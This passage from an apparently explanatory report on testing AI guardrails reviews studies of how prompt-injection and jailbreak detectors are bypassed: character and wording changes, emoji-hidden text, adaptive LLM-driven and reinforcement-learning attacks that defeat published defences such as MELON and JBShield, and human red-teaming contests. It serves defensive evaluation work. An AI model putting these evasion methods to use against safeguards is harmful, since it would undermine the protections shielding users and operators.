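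Qwen3Guard's score probably fell partly because Young's new prompts hid their harmful aim, whereas public benchmark prompts tend to state it openly. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard on 1,100 plainly harmful prompts, most of them newly written, and the guardrail caught 94.9%. This test differed from Young's in using Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which also flags borderline content. Still, a guardrail that had only memorised old prompts could not have done so well on new ones.

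Some of Young's labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled as an attack is a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died. There is no obvious reason for a guardrail trained to stop dangerous content to block this request, though there might be for a shop's chatbot. Young's experiment therefore shows that a guardrail can score well on a public benchmark and worse on another kind of prompt, but not how much of the drop comes from contamination.

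### Small changes to known attacks

Slightly altering known attacks also tests what a guardrail has learned. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guardrails this way in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, using 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They used twelve methods that change characters, such as swapping letters for lookalikes, and eight that change words or spellings. The table shows the share of attacks each guardrail classified as harmless, averaged over the methods.

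| Guardrail | Injections missed: unchanged | Characters changed | Wording changed | Jailbreaks missed: unchanged | Characters changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – | – |
| Meta Prompt Guard | under 1% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
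| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | – | – | 13% | 73% | 65% |

The unchanged columns matter because some guardrails missed many attacks even without changes. Azure Prompt Shield missed 41% of the unchanged injections and 63% of the reworded ones. This comparison is approximate because the unchanged injection figures appear to come from a larger set of 650 prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard had a near-perfect score on the unchanged injections but missed most of them once their characters were changed. The second version of Protect AI's guardrail resisted character changes far better than the first, but still missed two-thirds of the reworded injections.

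Hiding text inside emoji got every attack past every guardrail, and an attacker would choose the best method rather than the average one. However, Hackett and colleagues say they did not rigorously measure how well the altered prompts still worked on the model. Four of the five authors, including Garraghan, work at Mindgard, which has an interest in such findings. The vendors have also had since April 2025 or earlier to respond. The rewording methods based their changes on each guardrail's responses, a first step towards the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues later ran.

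### Commercial products and general models

A fixed test set can also expose a guardrail that recognises the form of an attack but not its content. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five guardrail products with general LLMs that they asked whether a prompt was harmful. Their test, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and over 5,000 jailbreak versions. Half of the score depends on avoiding false alarms, a quarter on catching plain harmful prompts and a quarter on catching jailbreaks, so a guardrail that never flagged anything would score 0.50.

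GPT-4 came first with 0.93. The best product, Nvidia's NeMo, which also prompts an LLM, scored 0.82, ahead of Lakera Guard (0.81), LLM Guard (0.70), LangKit (0.67) and Prompt Guard (0.65). LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful questions asked in plain language. (The paper's main table seems to have these two columns swapped, judging by its breakdown by category.) LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks and injections, so BELLS partly tested them on a task they were not built for. GPT-4 also helped to label the prompts, which may have favoured it, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

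The tests date from early 2025, and the larger successor by Waibl and colleagues, which covers 33 systems, partly reverses the result. On plain harmful prompts, the best specialised guardrails now match the best general LLMs and respond several times faster. General LLMs still do better on jailbreaks, mostly because they raise fewer false alarms. On prompt injection, which is the email team's problem, a small specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with 0.3% false positives, while no general LLM caught more than 69.2%. However, the LLMs were told to look for harm rather than injection, so better instructions might narrow that gap.

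Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in their own first run. A small model from the company Mistral had the top score, a suspicious 97%, and another Mistral model had written the synthetic test prompts. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A team that uses an LLM to write test attacks should therefore avoid using a related model as the guardrail, or at least check whether doing so inflates the score.

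### Harmless prompts and real traffic

The false positive rate depends just as much on the choice of prompts. Waibl and colleagues measured a rate of 0.0% for Qwen3Guard on 300 plain, clearly harmless prompts, which is an easy test. Over-blocking tests are harder because they use harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The NotInject collection, for example, contains harmless prompts with words typical of injections. Shire and Kim repeat its creators' warning that it may still understate over-blocking on realistic prompts.

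Whether a flag is a false alarm depends partly on policy. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks in BELLS-O but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. Waibl and colleagues count those flags as errors because the requests were harmless. A bank that sees no reason for customers to write to its chatbot in that style might be willing to block such requests.

Real users' prompts differ from both kinds of test prompt. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a curated collection of instructions to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the LLM it monitored. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target, but at those thresholds the detectors missed a large share of the attacks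 in some families.

Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of harmless Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. Fomin also tried four wordings of the instructions for an LLM judge. With one of them, the judge caught 93% of injections hidden in outside material but flagged 91% of the harmless emails in another test set. The email team therefore needs its users' own mail, with their permission, to estimate false alarms. Scoring live mail with the classifier, without blocking anything, would be better still.

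### Wrong labels and unreliable graders

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that, in a review of a guardrail's remaining failures on public benchmarks, most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were mislabelled. The guardrail's own developers judged the labels, so outsiders might find fewer mistakes. Even so, a two-point difference between guardrails means little if several per cent of the labels are wrong.

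Labels are enough to test a guardrail alone, but testing the guardrail and the model together also requires a grader, usually an AI judge like the two that disagreed so widely in Biroli's experiment. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such graders with people's verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three general-purpose LLMs found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If a test produced 100 harmful answers, the classifier would flag about 117 answers and the weakest LLM 6 or 7, so the same guardrail could look very bad or very good depending on the grader.

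Graders do worst on answers to adversarial prompts, which matter most here. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that many LLM judges come close to random guessing on these answers, and that averaging several judges does not solve the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person check 618 answers, chosen mainly because their grader was undecided or inconsistent on them. The grader had caught only 69% of the answers that the person considered harmful. Correcting the labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

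The email team can avoid most of this trouble because ordinary code can check whether the assistant sent a message the user did not request, as it did in the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues.

### A test set for the email assistant

A fixed test set is most useful for catching regressions, where a new version fails at something the old one could do. Even routine retraining can cause them. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random seeds, the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A team that retrained its classifier but kept the old threshold could end up with a guardrail that behaves very differently.

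Fixed tests can also reveal serious faults. Young found that two guardrail models sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them, Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template around the prompt, so a configuration mistake could lower accuracy by about 20 points.

To build its test set, the email team should first sort its attacks into families by the trick they use, such as direct commands, appeals from a supposed colleague or text hidden in attachments. It should then remove near-duplicates within the test set and between the test and training data. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, are nearly identical to others in it. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one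 attack family made the same underlying request, so they had to build 850 prompts with different requests to test that family properly.

Next, the team should keep some whole attack families out of training. If it splits the attacks at random, paraphrases of each trick will appear in both the training and test sets, and the test will mostly measure memorization. All of one user's harmless messages should likewise stay in the same set. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points to a similar method that holds out whole datasets and fixes one threshold for all of them at a low false positive rate. The team should choose that threshold on harmless mail that it does not use for scoring. It should then freeze the test set and record a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

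The results might look like this invented example, with 95% intervals:

| Category | Emails | Flagged | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks: direct commands (family used in training) | 200 | 196 | 98% | 95–99% |
| Attacks: appeals from a colleague (held out) | 60 | 33 | 55% | 42–67% |
| Attacks: text hidden in attachments (held out) | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18–45% |
| Harmless: ordinary mail | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.9% |
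| Harmless: mail full of instructions | 300 | 36 | 12% | 9–16% |

The overall detection rate is 80% only because two-thirds of the attacks are direct commands. With equal numbers from each family, it would be 61%. Separate rows for each family also show when an improvement on one causes a loss on another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one attack family could make it catch fewer of others.

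To compare two versions, the team should look at the emails on which they disagree. Suppose the new version catches eight attacks that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence that the new version is better is weak. The team should still check the two new misses, because an attacker who already uses one of those emails will now succeed.

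A held-out family also stops testing how the classifier handles unseen tricks once the team has studied the classifier's failures on it and retrained the classifier to catch them. The colleague appeals can still reveal regressions after that, but the team needs a new family to test unseen tricks.

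## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

The email team's held-out attack families are a more realistic test than its first one, but nobody wrote them after studying the classifier. In an adaptive evaluation, attackers study the defence and then design attacks against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) specifies that the attack should come after the defence is complete and that only the threat model should limit the attacker. The paper is about image recognition, where researchers learned early how much difference adaptive evaluation makes.

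### Lessons from image recognition

An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. To find one, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score. The attacker changes the pixels accordingly and repeats the calculation, sometimes thousands of times.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance by rounding pixel values or resizing the image at random. The misleading images still existed, but the usual gradient-based search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or averaged the gradient over many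 random choices, and the search worked again. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of these defences encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros. Its developers also trained the classifier on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack cut that to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

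By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they chose. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had used attacks that maximised a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The new attacks relied on known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. No single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated and had to be tailored to each defence.

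In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) had already turned such failures into a checklist. The checklist tells developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may depend on a secret, such as a random number, only if developers can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

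Many items on the checklist test the attack. Giving the attacker more access or more room to change the input should never lower the success rate. The search should run long enough that doubling its length doesn't raise the success rate. The attack should also defeat a system with no defence, or one that other people have already broken. If it fails these checks, the attack is probably faulty, and a low success rate is not evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

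### Why text is harder to attack automatically

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that gradients work less well on text than on images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word. They add that people were still better than programs at finding the worst inputs. Success is also harder to define, because whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, while a mislabelled image is plainly an error. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could filter its answers with the same AI judge that the testers use, and would then get a perfect score whether or not the judge was any good.

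Testing standards slipped when researchers turned to LLMs, partly because good automated attacks were lacking. Nasr and colleagues found that developers mostly tested LLM defences on lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than testing practice in image recognition a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

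Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting defences** add instructions or markers to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- **Trained defences** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) change the model itself by training it on examples of attacks.
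- **Detectors** (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers like the email team's.
- **Secret-based defences** (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

The automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising attempts to propose better ones. For most of the prompt-injection defences, an LLM wrote new injections based on earlier ones, and a second LLM graded each result from 1 to 10. The attacker could see the AI agent's response and, if the defence was a detector, the detector's verdict and confidence score. It had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent reads messages and uses tools.

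The main attack against the other defences used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attacking LLM had no safety training, and Nasr and colleagues gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each sample.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for two of the underlying models. The fixed attack is a standard injection template that comes with AgentDojo.

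| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
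| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack eventually worked, and the median covers only those scenarios. The Protect AI rows leave out some attack goals, so the 81% success rate there on GPT-5 Mini doesn't mean the detector made the model more vulnerable.

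The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A team that used only this attack would have learned nothing about what its guardrail added, and would have missed that an adaptive attacker could hijack the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was wider with some other models. When Nasr and colleagues put Spotlighting in front of MetaSecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded in 1% of scenarios and the adaptive one in 99%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack reached 96%.

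The remaining defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack got past RPO in 98% of cases and past Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tried. It also made a model protected by Data Sentinel perform the attacker's task instead of its assigned one, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

An attack on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker was told how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent calls the same tools both times, MELON attributes the calls to the outside text and flags an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacking LLM that had not been told about this check succeeded 76% of the time. After Nasr and colleagues described the check to it, the LLM soon wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose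 to 95%.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In one experiment, the attacking model raised its score by having the target repeat a long string, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The study leaves out an important group of defences called "plan-then-execute" designs. In these, the model decides which tools to call before it reads any outside text, so an injection cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. An assistant that has to read an email before it knows what to do cannot plan everything in advance.

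*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary code protected secrets better than models did. An LLM attacker refined its injections over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The application code also checked each answer before the user received it, and this check let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret directly, so this result is better evidence for hard limits than for output classifiers in general.

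### Why extra detectors did not solve the problem

An attacker who gets feedback can search for a single text that gets past every layer of defence. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. They also tested detectors placed in front of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Without a detector, the adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Adding PromptGuard or Protect AI left the rate at 94% or 95%, while Model Armor lowered it to 82% and PIGuard to 64%.

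Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office text. One presented the attacker's goal, deleting a file, as a routine step that company policy required after rescheduling a meeting. A detector that flagged such text would also flag a lot of genuine office text. PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat in this experiment, and it had also struck the best balance between detection and false alarms in the injection test by Waibl and colleagues. But with PIGuard in place, the agent completed only 39% of users' tasks instead of 74%. PIGuard might have been easier to beat at a threshold that users would tolerate.

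*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in layered defences against jailbreaks. One pipeline stopped every general-purpose attack on a set of very harmful requests, but an attack that targeted its layers in turn succeeded on 71% of those requests.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, detectors raised the median number of attempts before a success from 13 to between 21 and 46. The extra attempts might give the email team time to notice a run of blocked messages from one sender, if someone is watching for it.

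### Evidence from other research groups

Carlini is an author of all the image-recognition studies above and of the one by Nasr and colleagues, so similar results from other groups are important. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported such results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences for agents and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

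Attacks have also become easier to automate than Tramèr and colleagues expected in 2020. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an LLM to write injections using only the defended system's outputs, and found that leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. Such training stalls if the target is so strong that every attempt fails, because the attacking model has no successes to learn from. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the testers' model had not learned to attack effectively. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses this problem by training the attacker on a series of increasingly robust models. The trained attacker also worked on models and tasks that were not used in training.

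### One attempt compared with fifteen

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured what an attacker gains from several rounds of feedback. They set three leading models against one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or approve a paper on false authority. In each of 945 contests, one model attacked and another defended for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier attempt and response, while the defender started afresh each round, as an email assistant might with each new message.

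| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the contests ended. (The conference abstract gives slightly different figures, from 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.)

These figures alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything. By the retry formula, an attacker who makes 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36. Feedback clearly mattered in these scenarios, but three scenarios are a small sample.

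In another control, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defending model started afresh each round and in 31% when it kept the conversation history. If real attackers can open a new session, an evaluation that keeps that history between attempts could therefore make an assistant look safer than it is.

Jain and colleagues also saved the successful attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally defeated, but in only 12% on the other models. So even attacks from an adaptive test become a weak fixed test when a team reuses them on a different system.

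Adaptive tests can still reveal partial improvements. An added paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later contradictions cut attack success across six scenarios from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on false authority, successes fell to zero out of 45, while in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45. A team could use such per-scenario results to decide what to fix next, which it could not do with a single overall rate.

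### A defence that others broke and rebuilt

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that monitors a model's activations for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that no adaptive attacks succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that the developers did not describe in detail what their attack optimised and had not published its code.

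Derya and Sunar built attacks with full access to the model and the JBShield detector, using up to 600 search steps per prompt. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse usually triggered the detector, and succeeded at most 6% of the time. When the attack also aimed to lower the harmful-content signal, success rose to as much as 53%. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold every time, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals are present, so suppressing one was enough to avoid detection.

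Derya and Sunar tried 100 prompts, and the search produced a candidate attack for 88 of them. The 53% success rate is a share of those 88, or 47 prompts. A simpler attack that only lowered the harmful-content signal produced 94 candidates and had a reported success rate of 50%, which is also 47 prompts. The more elaborate attack therefore succeeded on no more of the 100 prompts than the simpler one.

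Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement that compares activations across several layers of the model and flags unusual patterns. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a stronger result than JBShield's original 0% because it comes with a detailed account of the attacker's access. But Derya and Sunar, like JBShield's developers, chose the attacks used to test their own defence. They also cite earlier work that defeated related detectors, and somebody else may find a better attack than their best one.

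### Questions to ask of a good result

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak guardrail that asks an LLM to grade each prompt from 0 to 9, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. The guardrail calculates a score from the probability the LLM assigns to each digit. Zhang and colleagues report strong robustness, including to adaptive attacks, with few false positives. JBShield's developers could have made much the same claim, so readers need to know what the adaptive attacks involved to judge this one.

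An attacker described as "adaptive" may not know anything about the guardrail. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who refines a query over a limited number of rounds, using the protected model's earlier responses. The rise in attack success against MELON from 76% to 95% suggests that it makes a large difference whether the attacker also has the guardrail's grading instructions and the example prompts that set its scale.

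The next question is whether the attacker could see SelfGrader's score and tried to lower it, because a guardrail can pass a test much more easily when the attacker learns only whether the prompt was blocked.

The results also depend on how success was defined and how long the attacks ran. Zhang and colleagues assume that their AI judge reliably recognises a successful jailbreak, but the grader studies in the previous section give good reason to doubt this. If the success rate was still rising when the attempts ran out, the final figure understates the risk.

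SelfGrader also has a theorem that bounds how far its score can differ from an ideal score. The bound requires enough suitable examples and covers only queries within the range of the evaluation. Attackers look for prompts outside that range, so the theorem cannot replace an attack test. These questions do not imply that SelfGrader is weak, and an independent group could answer most of them by attacking it.

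### How strong the test attacker should be

Many developers object that no real attacker has unlimited time, full access and a copy of the defence's technical paper. They might reasonably ask why an email assistant should have to withstand an attacker who has all three.

The main argument for testing a defence against the strongest possible attacker is that one successful attack is enough to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues recommend imagining an "infinitely thorough" opponent who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. Athalye and colleagues add that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Limits on the attacker's effort also go out of date, because a search that needs an expert this year may be done by a free program next year.

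A guardrail, however, protects a particular product from particular people. Carlini and colleagues themselves call for "reasonable constraints" on the attacker, and say that a test of a spam filter should differ from a test of a self-driving car's vision. A company can limit how often someone tries, close accounts and investigate repeated failures, but a test with unlimited attempts does not account for these measures. Rando and colleagues also mention the view that a complex system of safeguards may be good enough if it makes harm sufficiently unlikely, even without a guarantee. If every defence eventually fails, a worst-case test cannot help a team choose between two of them, even though one may take attackers ten times as much effort to break.

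The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the actual experiments used few enough attempts that almost anyone could send that many emails. Nasr and colleagues argue for testing against attackers with large computing resources, but their search against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed fewer than 50 attempts per success, whatever the defence. Jain and colleagues allowed only 15 attempts.

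The attacker's access was less realistic than the number of attempts. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant does not normally see a detector's confidence score or watch the agent call its tools. Participants in the email contest got much less feedback, and teams needed 89 submissions on average to beat the text classifier. That is more than the automated attack needed, but still well within reach of one determined person. (The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.)

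A team can use both approaches. It can first give the attacker full knowledge and plenty of feedback to find out whether a reliable attack exists. It can then remove some of that access, limit the attempts to what its own logs and account rules would allow, and measure how much harder the attack becomes. If the attack works in the first test but fails in the second, the protection depends on keeping the detector's scores private and on somebody enforcing the limits.

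*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, clearly states the limits on its test attacker. The attacker receives a written description of the defence and a summary of what it blocked, but cannot see the model's internal states, and has 200 attempts per case. Readers can therefore interpret the result even if they think these limits are too generous or too strict. The limit of 200 attempts also seems sensible, since the search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts.

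### What an adaptive evaluation has to report

At a minimum, a report should let another team repeat the test and judge whether the attacker was strong enough. For the email classifier, it might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Classifier 1.3 with a threshold of 0.90, frozen before the test |
| Definition of success | The assistant sends a message that the user did not request, confirmed by code |
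| Attacker's knowledge | The classifier's weights, its threshold and a description of its training data |
| Feedback | Whether the classifier blocked each email and whether the assistant sent the message, but no score |
| Budget | 500 emails per goal, and one week for two people to fit the attack to the classifier |
| Methods | A search guided by an LLM, modified for this classifier, and manual attempts |
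| Success with fixed attacks | 3 of 60 goals (5%) |
| Success with adaptive attacks | 18 of 60 goals (30%) within 50 emails, 33 (55%) within 200 and 36 (60%) within 500 |
| Same attack without the classifier | 57 of 60 goals (95%) within 500 emails |
| False positives at the same threshold | 0.5% of ordinary mail and 12% of mail full of instructions |
| Testers | Two engineers who did not build the classifier |

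The result without the classifier shows that the attack works and how much protection the classifier adds. Across the three budgets, most successes came within 200 emails, so running the same search for longer would probably add few more, though a different method might find others. With only 60 goals, the final success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 71%. The team should also publish the attack code, or at least give it to reviewers, because JBShield's 0% was hard to check without the full details of its attack.

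If the team retrains the classifier on the 36 successful attacks, it has a new defence, and the attackers need to start again with knowledge of the new version.

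## Human red-teaming, competitions and bug bounties

Automated attackers mostly recombine published tricks. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search program wrote. To find new strategies, companies and governments still ask people to attack AI systems. They hire specialists, run public competitions with prizes, or offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness that meets published conditions. The results usually come as a count of successes or hours, and both depend heavily on how the organisers set up the exercise.

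### Setting up an exercise

The organisers first have to define the target and what counts as defeating it. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a narrow bounty in April 2026. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 past all five biological safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Applicants needed relevant experience, and the bounty covered only the Codex desktop application. If nobody had won, that would have been evidence about five questions in one product, but little evidence about the ChatGPT website.

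Organisers also decide what to tell the testers. In the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues explained how each guardrail worked and pointed to papers about it, but withheld the assistant's system prompt and the exact names of its tools. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers full details of the defence, although participants in their own contest did not know that any defence might be present.

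Some testers get more information than a real attacker would. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt-injection competition against AI agents. Participants saw the agent's whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound, although more skilled attackers could exceed them.

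The rules for counting successes can change the reported success rate severalfold. In the same competition, participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios, an attack also counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, but only about half of those met the other conditions, so the published rate was 8.5%.

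Pay affects which attacks people look for. Nasr and colleagues gave each successful prompt a score of 5,000 minus its length in tokens. They also paid $200 for the shortest one in each challenge, and a participant could take the prize from the current holder by submitting a shorter prompt. Participants therefore had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked, so a count of successes from this contest probably includes many versions of the same idea.

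A prize that only the first finder can win is also worth less to each competitor than its full amount. If ten equally able people pursue a $25,000 prize and one of them is certain to win, each can expect $2,500 on average. That is good pay for a day's work but only $25 an hour if the attack takes 100 hours to develop, so such a bounty may attract few people to the hardest problems.

Someone then has to check whether the claimed attacks worked. In a large 2025 competition, an AI judge made the first decision and experts at the British and American governments' AI institutes reviewed appeals. Nasr and colleagues also needed human judges because their automatic scoring sometimes failed.

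After a company fixes a weakness, testers should attack the system again. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6, its staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and retest. The Decoder reports that the UK government's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. However, the testers could not verify how well the final version worked because the deployed system had a configuration problem.

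### What three competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the 2025 competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran for a month with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 scenarios, such as shopping or handling medical records. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe followed it on the same platform, with three weeks of attacks and $40,000 in prizes.

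| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant, Phase 1 (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | 621 | 370,724 | about 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Agents, 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Agents, successor (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

Readers cannot use the last column to rank the targets, because the tasks, rules and participants differed. The rate for a single competition can also depend on what the successes are divided by. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides them by user sessions instead of attempts and gets an average of 12.7%. By that measure, instructions hidden in outside material, which is the kind of attack the email team faces, had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly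 to the agent.

As in the email contest, a low attack success rate per attempt greatly understated exposure to attack. In the successor competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models, at 0.5%, but attackers still defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended, although many of their successes reused earlier attacks.

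A few skilled people had a large effect on the results. One participant wrote all 63 versions of a template that presented the conversation as a simulation, and the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer. In the email contest, teams needed an average of 89 submissions to beat the text classifier, with a standard deviation of 426, so a few teams must have needed far more than the rest.

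A team may spend hundreds of submissions developing an attack on one level and then reuse it on other levels in a few tries. The success rate per submission therefore partly reflects where teams chose to practise, so Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count the share of teams that eventually solve a level.

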